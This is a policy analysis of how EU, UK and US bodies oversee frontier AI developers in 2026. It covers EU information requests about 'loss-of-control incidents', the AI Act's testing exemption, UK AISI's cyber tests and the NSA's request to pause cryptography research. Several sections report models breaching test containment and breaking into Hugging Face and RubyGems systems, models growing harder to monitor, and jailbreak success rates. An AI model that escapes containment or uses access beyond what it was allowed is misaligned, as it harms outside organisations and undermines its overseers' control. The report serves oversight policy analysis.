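The AI Office had few people for the work. TechTimes puts its staff at about 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The safety team is probably the same evaluation unit that Stan put at 36 people, counted at a slightly different time. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for regulation and compliance, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the pace and resourcing of enforcement were drawing criticism by October.

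The office got some outside help by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opening separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower channel could matter most for incidents like these, since employees may know about an escape long before anyone else.

### Sorting out the requests for information

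News reports disagree about when the Commission sent its first requests for information and who received them. The best evidence for the date is Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August. In an interview for that article, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) mentions 1 September, but as the day the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

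The confusion about the recipients arose because the Commission was asking about two subjects at once. Virkkunen told Euractiv that requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies, and that a separate set about security went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Mätzler similarly said that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training, which could be read to mean that all of them had to answer questions about safety.

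The security questions covered three subjects:

- how developers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Virkkunen later described the first subject more broadly. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October she included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

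It is not certain that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in August. Virkkunen named no companies and said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. When Euractiv asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately.

Press reports named the two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in October. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Brussels was demanding information from both. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of them. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews article, the AI Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says Virkkunen disclosed in a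 speech in Dublin on 14 October that both companies had received requests. She mentioned requests in the speech but, as Constantin points out, did not name the companies.

On 25 November, the European Commission confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about "recent loss-of-control incidents", which settled the doubt about the recipients. There were therefore at least two rounds of requests, a general one on 24 August and a later one about the incidents, which the Commission did not date. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the news outlet Rapporteur described the November questions as a request for additional information, so there may have been a third round.

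The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". This matches the two-step procedure Euractiv describes, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company does not answer the first, and can fine the company if it does not answer the second. A company could therefore delay by not answering the first letter, but it would risk a fine if it sent a misleading reply.

### What the scientific panel did

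The scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered the loss-of-control incidents, technical developments that affect how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every time their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Asking about every breach is especially useful because the company doesn't get to judge which incidents were serious enough to report. If the August requests had included this question and OpenAI had received them, the company would have had to consider whether to mention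 RubyGems before outside researchers did.

Uuk's summary of the Rapporteur article also covers reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed the same problem on 9 October, so this question may have come from its members. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel.

The panel's chair and vice-chair also discussed cooperation with two other bodies that advise on the AI Act. They met the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on 16 November and the European Artificial Intelligence Board on 18 November. Regular contact with the Board could be useful because the AI Office does not have to tell the Board about alerts that the Office closes.

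On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person. The AI Office reported on its enforcement and invited members to suggest topics for future work. Members then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The Commission's account of this meeting mentions the panel's job of alerting the AI Office, but no alert. The Commission does not have to publish alerts, so there may have been one. But the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work, so it had probably not gathered the 31 votes for an alert about a particular model.

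The members had good reasons not to issue an alert. The AI Office already knew about the incidents, and the panel could get its questions into a formal request without the 20 signatures it needs to request documents itself. All this took less than seven weeks, whereas in the worked example above, which follows the formal procedure, the AI Office's first decision on the alert came after 95 days.

Unlike an alert, however, the informal advice did not start the two-week deadline or make it easier for the AI Office to evaluate a model. The AI Office also chooses which of the panel's questions to send and has no deadline for considering the answers. The arrangement worked in this case because the AI Office wanted the panel's help. It would be much less useful if the panel's members were worried about a model and the AI Office was not.

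### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market or in service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that it is unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes from a test environment and affects real systems.

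Küsters argues that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The test was internal and the model unreleased, so Article 2(8) exempts it, and the duty to report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models that are on the market. Küsters regards this as a structural gap, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts it with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

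One reply is that at least one of the models has been released. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is available in Europe and that its provider must secure it and report serious incidents. This is a good argument about Sol, but OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. Sol also may not have been on the market when the test began, since DW reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, the month of the breach. The argument could be stronger against Anthropic, because TechTimes describes only one of its three models as an internal research model. The exemption may not cover the other two if they were on sale in the EU at the time of the tests.

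Others argue that a model's escape ends the exemption. Risto Uuk, who heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. The exception for real-world testing offers some support, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not really describe an unplanned break-in. It is more convincing to argue simply that the exemption covers research, testing and development, and that breaking into another company is none of these, even if it begins during a test.

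The purpose of the law also counts against a broad exemption. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially by trying to bring out dangerous behaviour. It would be odd for the EU to require such tests but ignore a model's escape from one. But the duty to test applies to models on the market, so this argument does not cover a model that is never put on the market.

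The Commission also made a bolder argument, telling MLex that internal use of a model, such as the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might itself count as placing the model on the market. If so, the exemption would not apply, and neither would the objection that Article 55 covers only marketed models. The Commission has not committed to this reading and plans to assess incidents case by case. If it adopted the reading generally, it would have to explain what testing the exemption still covered, since the exemption applies only before a model reaches the market.

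Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to clarify its interpretation as soon as possible. If the exemption turns out to cover escaped models, he thinks the EU would need to update the Act.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, who sits on the scientific panel, take a middle position in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). They conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but may not require companies to report future incidents. OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, but this does not settle whether it was legally required to, since a company may report an incident out of caution or to stay on good terms with its regulator.

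The case that the EU rules cover the breach seems somewhat stronger than the case against, mainly because a released model took part and the harm occurred outside the test. But an unreleased model was also involved, which would give a company facing a large fine a respectable defence. The Commission can still ask most of its questions without first winning the argument about Article 2(8). OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and how they contain and monitor models during tests is relevant to whether they manage the risks of those models properly.

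### Later steps

Neither company's answers to the Commission are public. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The Commission told Euractiv that it was discussing planned changes to alignment and control techniques with OpenAI and other leading developers. By early December it had not announced a model evaluation, a measure under Article 93 or a fine over the incidents.

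Uuk reports that three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The organisations ask the Commission to follow up its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify the computing power and test results that developers declare. The incidents especially support this second demand, because much of what the AI Office knew about them came from the companies.

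Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, doubts that the powers are sufficient. He told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models' access to the European market and that its strongest penalty is a fine. The first claim is wrong, since Article 93 provides for restriction, withdrawal and recall. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) also lists restricting access among the new powers. Scannell has a stronger objection, which is that a ban might achieve little if the model remained available on the internet.

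A ban would have been even less useful against the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had never put it on sale. To prevent a similar escape, the Commission would have to get the developer to change how it tests and contains its models, and the developer's best argument for refusing would rest on Article 2(8).

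## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, often before their release, and publishes blunt warnings about what they can do. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it has no legal power over the companies that make the models. The companies give it access voluntarily, and no British law requires anyone to act when it finds a danger.

### What AISI is and where it sits

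The government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its mission, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) explains that the new name reflected a focus on national security risks and crime.

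AISI's place in government has become less clear. Its website still describes it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by autumn 2026 a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had taken over the science brief. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds a post in both the new department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. In October, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave evidence to Parliament on a panel with one senior official from the new department and one from the Cabinet Office. Narayan is the most obvious person to handle a warning from AISI, but no law makes him responsible for doing so.

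AISI has no statute of its own either. Soon after taking office in 2024, Kyle told executives of the large technology companies about a planned AI Bill, which eWeek reports would have turned the institute into an "arm's length government body". No such law exists. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This works well for a program that reads X-rays, which a medical regulator can check, but less well for a general-purpose model, because no regulator is responsible for the model itself.

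### What rests on law and what on agreement

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. A committee of MPs reached the same conclusion in November. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". In practice, each step depends on somebody's choice:

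| Step | Basis | If the company is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives AISI a model before release | Agreement | AISI has to wait for the version that customers can use |
| AISI publishes its findings | The government's choice, subject to any promise of confidentiality | AISI may publish anyway, but risks losing access next time |
| The company fixes the model or delays its release | The company's own policy | Ministers can only appeal to the company |
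| The company reports an AI incident | Agreement | The government may learn of it from the press |

In September 2026 AISI lost some of this goodwill for reasons largely unrelated to its work. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a blunter explanation, "because they're American companies".

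The Trump administration soon reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The interruption had lasted only 17 days, but a company can easily launch a model in that time. Anthropic also limited AISI's access by declining to submit a model for the second time in a month, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

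### The December 2026 test

AISI's warning about OpenAI's Astra models is a good test of this arrangement because the evidence was strong and both the government and the company took it seriously. The evidence came from tests on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it in consultation with the NCSC. The designers worked out in advance how an attacker might get in, and they put the design through a security review. They planted no way in, so a model could succeed only by finding weaknesses they had missed.

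Both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the only other run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power. AISI puts the model's median cost at $168, which almost any criminal could afford.

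In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Less than eight months later, AISI reported that two models could reliably defeat Zero Energy, a simulation of a hardened network that it had expected to remain undefeated for some time. AFP reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) that the speed of progress had surprised AISI. This was awkward for an institute whose original mission was to minimise surprise, but without the test the government would have been surprised later, and probably with worse consequences.

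Some conditions made the attack easier than a real one. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so they skipped part of an attacker's work. The error probably doesn't explain the result, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network. The network also had no security team watching it. A real company might have noticed an intruder during those five hours and shut it out, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would do against an alert defender.

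AISI switched off the cyber safeguards, and how much this matters depends on how well they work. When OpenAI used "jailbreaks" to try to trick Astra into ignoring its restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through, and a patient attacker can try many times. OpenAI has other defences, such as stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, but these would not help if someone stole the model.

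AISI said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the second ability, apart from the missing defenders and the head start. It is weaker evidence of the first, because it is a single simulated network.

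### Who had to act

Nobody had to act on AISI's finding. In a post, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security fixes faster, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The advice is sensible, and giving it was probably the most useful thing the government could do quickly. But it leaves the work to thousands of potential victims, who can ignore the advice, and includes no request to the one company that controls the models.

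OpenAI had already acted under its own policy. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It suspended internal development work that lacked newly required security controls, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns*. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out further plans to secure the company's research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and expand its alignment research. In September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*.

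The main known restrictions on Astra therefore came from OpenAI, most of them months before AISI published. AISI's result still had some value for the policy, because it gave outsiders a reason to believe OpenAI's self-assigned rating and would make it embarrassing for the company to lower that rating later. But the result did not trigger the safeguards, and both models were already on the market when it was published.

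It helped that AISI and OpenAI agreed. Suppose that next year another developer rates its new model one level below Critical, and a week before the launch AISI finds that it should be rated Critical. AISI can show the company its evidence and publish a warning, and Narayan can repeat his October appeal to developers. If the company still disagrees, it can launch the model on schedule. OpenAI's response to Astra doesn't show how a company would act in this case, because OpenAI was following its own judgement.

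### The October hearing and the committee's report

Before the Zero Energy result appeared, Parliament had already taken up the question of whether to make testing and reporting compulsory. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face breach. She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

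The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then invited the companies to appear before it. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions the committee might ask. One is whether the law should require safety tests before release or let companies decide whether a model needs independent testing. Another is whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, such as deception by a model, unauthorised copying and signs that people were losing control.

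The committee heard three panels on 13 October, according to its witness list, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first consisted of Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving, who all work on AI or its risks. The second consisted of senior policy staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. De Zoete was on the third with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, and Alexandra Jones, who leads science and innovation at the business department.

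The order of the panels put some pressure on the companies. The committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain that they had left over safety concerns, then immediately put their evidence to the companies. It also asked how the companies worked with AISI, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said afterwards that Parliament could not allow AI companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

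The evidence left the committee convinced that Britain needs more than voluntary cooperation. Its report of 18 November praises AISI's work as "invaluable" but identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Several concern powers that the Commission has and British ministers lack:

- legal powers to get access to models
- mandatory reporting of incidents
- a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment

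The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants controls on how companies train, contain and internally use models before release. These controls could cover an escape like the one at OpenAI, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. The committee suggests that Britain may also need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety.

By convention, the government replies to a select committee's report within two months, so its reply is due around 18 January 2027. No such convention applies to AISI, so the government scientists who found the danger cannot expect a reasoned reply from ministers.

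### The state of legislation

The government has already rejected one of the committee's main ideas, a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that he opposed such a law. He argued that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. The rejection is consistent with Narayan's promise to legislate "wherever necessary" only if the government does not consider mandatory testing necessary.

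The MP Alex Sobel presented an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. A text of the same name from the campaign group ControlAI, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would ban the development and use of superintelligent systems in Britain and create powers to monitor and control AI. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support Sobel's bill, which makes it unlikely to pass, but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

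The government supports the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the bill's main purpose is to protect networks and information systems. In May 2026 an MP asked whether ministers would amend it to deal with AI models that find software flaws, according to Westminster Brief. The committee said in October that it would compare the bill's protections with the evidence it was hearing on safety tests and incident reports. A law that makes networks harder to attack would help with the danger that AISI found, but it would not by itself give AISI access to the next model.

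### Does voluntary access buy candour?

Supporters of the voluntary system can argue that it gives companies more reason to be open. A company that gives a model to a regulator may be providing evidence for a fine, so its lawyers have reason to share as little as possible. Researchers without a regulator's powers are less threatening and can find faults to fix before launch, so the company has reason to show them an unfinished model and discuss its weaknesses openly.

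AISI's record makes this plausible. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In May a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the leading companies. For the Zero Energy test, AISI needed versions of the models with their cyber safeguards off, which the public cannot get, so OpenAI presumably helped. The Commission can demand access, but four months after gaining that power it had not announced an evaluation.

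None of this proves that companies are candid because AISI lacks powers. They may cooperate because its staff are very good at finding faults, in which case mandatory tests would still benefit them. Or they may cooperate because they hope to avoid legislation. If so, the prospect of a law helps the voluntary system work, and a minister who rules one out weakens it. Bank supervisors can demand documents and impose penalties but still have frequent informal conversations with banks, which offers some reassurance that legal powers need not end such contact.

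The argument against relying on goodwill is that companies are most likely to withhold it when a warning matters most. A company has little reason to refuse a test it expects to pass, but much more reason if it is behind schedule, suspects a problem or faces pressure from its own government. Dependence on the companies could also make AISI reluctant to criticise them, although its December report shows no sign of this. In her letter, Onwurah raised a related worry about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research.

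Reynolds's objection to a British law is the most serious. If Parliament required tests before release, an American developer could launch its model in Britain later, or not at all. The EU has the same problem, but its market is much larger, and developers have continued to sell there under the AI Act. Britain could reduce the risk by asking for tests that companies already carry out for the EU or the United States. A British law would still not settle what a company should do if the White House told it not to release a model outside the United States.

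On balance, candour is a good reason to keep AISI's researchers out of enforcement, but not to leave Britain without anyone who can compel companies to act. Parliament could give that power to a separate regulator and keep AISI as a scientific adviser. A duty to report incidents would put even less at risk, since companies already have to report serious incidents to the EU and would not have to hand over a model.

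Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another response, making AISI less dependent on early access. They would like it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers and to do more research on how to verify what AI companies and agents do. This would make AISI more useful when companies withhold their models from it, but it would not replace early testing, because a danger AISI finds after release has already reached the public.

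### The international network

Britain's institute has inspired others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link such institutes in an international network, whose members compare methods, run joint tests and share research. Several members, as well as evaluators in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models. Sharing the software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test and check a worrying result.

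Members of the network can pass warnings to one another, and the governments at Seoul intended them to share information about models' risks and incidents. But the network rests on a statement of intent, not a treaty, so an institute has no duty to tell the others when it finds a dangerous model or to respond when it hears of one. An institute that finds a dangerous model may also be unable to share details that are secret or that it has promised a company to keep confidential.

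In the September dispute, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the British institute, even though the United States belongs to the network and has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a government can delay an ally's access to a model, it can also delay a warning about that model. An institute in a smaller country, with less expertise to offer in return, would probably find it harder to get such a decision reversed.

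## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and federal powers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a testing body much like Britain's institute, and it has no more legal power over developers. Other federal agencies have had more effect. In autumn 2026, three leading AI companies reportedly paused some of their research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered two of those companies to hand over documents about safety incidents. But neither agency has a clear legal power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

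### Three names in three years

President Biden's administration set up the center as the AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. It became the AI companies' main point of contact in the federal government and focused on national security risks. In autumn 2026 its name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

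The center is small and has had trouble keeping a director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director, and would have to take any alarming test result to the commerce secretary while running both organizations.

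The center also has no statute of its own. A bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would give it one, and the House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment, which he withdrew because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but Congress would have to add any power to compel action separately.

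### Testing by agreement

The center gets access to models through agreements with their developers. It signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says these agreements let the center test models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with fewer safeguards or none.

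In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks and tested how easily a user could get them to help with something harmful. With a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The center could publish these figures, but it could not make DeepSeek fix anything. Anyone could already download the models, so even a ban would have left copies in circulation. The finding also suited the US government, which wants other countries to buy American AI. It may still be accurate, but that interest is a reason to want the center's testers to be independent.

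More recently, the center worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models, to test for chemical risks under a joint research agreement. Their benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. A beginner who cannot tell which answers are correct may not get very far with them.

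The more worrying result was that the models did not refuse more often when a question carried a high risk and little benefit, although Scale's researchers had expected them to. Even models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse such results and make the policy decisions. However, no law makes anyone in the government responsible for handling this result.

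Outsiders now learn much less about the center's work. ABC News reports that the center stopped publishing its evaluations, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said that the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear the White House could tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think a closer connection could bring the center more money and influence. A company is more likely to listen to testers who have the president's attention. But the White House could bury a warning it found inconvenient, and if the center no longer publishes, hardly anyone would notice. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

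### What the 2026 orders changed

The order behind the center's latest name changed vocabulary more than law. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026. It replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), in the federal government's official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). That definition might determine which models a future law covers.

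The heads of large technology companies signed a separate accord at the White House. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration had not explained how it would check that they kept their promises. He also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. Clayton's force may become a natural place to send warnings, but the government describes the accord as voluntary, so it does not give Clayton the power to compel companies to act.

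### The labs' warning about encryption

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the cryptography episode began when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google warned the NSA and the center that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The discussions had been going on since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

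Anthropic and OpenAI described their findings publicly in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected methods. Two people told the Financial Times that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a very widely used form of encryption, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

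Up to this point the channel worked well. The companies reported a danger before anyone had exploited it. The NSA had the experts to understand the report and a strong interest in responding, since foreign spies could use the same weaknesses against the American government.

According to Faisal's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. In mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff not to use its AI systems on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

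The reports differ on how far the companies complied. A Reuters article, reprinted as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. They said Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei, writing the same weekend, thought it unclear whether all the companies had paused.

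The joint statement neither announced nor denied a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they defended testing models for this ability before release, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The most likely explanation is that they had stopped most of the research but wanted to resume it. They may also have kept some testing going, which the NSA's request for a small team would have allowed.

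### The warning to everyone else

The government also had to warn the people who use the encryption, and did so less well. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but on the same day it said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages.

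They are not strictly contradictory, because a serious weakness can take years to exploit. But readers had to work this out for themselves, and according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how bad the threat was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The companies and the White House issued coordinated statements on 5 December, partly to calm people.

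In response to the warning, eight large technology companies supported the NSA's advice to move quickly to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before, and Google and Mozilla also sped up their plans. These companies could act without knowing the details of the weaknesses because safer methods already existed and the NSA could tell them to switch. A warning that a model might escape from its developer would be harder to act on, since the public cannot install a replacement for the model.

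### What legal force the request had

The NSA's request probably had no legal force of its own. The agency sets security rules for government systems that handle classified information, but that role does not let it order a private company to stop doing mathematics. It has not publicly confirmed the request or cited a law for it.

Geo News reports that the NSA has shared proposals with AI companies under which people in the industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would also get a first look at significant code-breaking results, and companies would limit what their customers could do in this area. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

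A formal ban on publishing results would face legal obstacles. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled exports of American cryptography, and in the 1990s the government tried to restrict many advanced encryption programs but eventually failed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code as speech. A company could use this decision to challenge such a ban. It would have a weaker case if the government only restricted access to a particular model or attached conditions to a contract. The government often requires clearances for sensitive work that it commissions, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

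The companies had reasons to comply anyway. They may have agreed with the NSA. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research is done and who sees the results. A company that needs the NSA's goodwill for its next launch may also find it hard to refuse a request, even if the law lets it refuse. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

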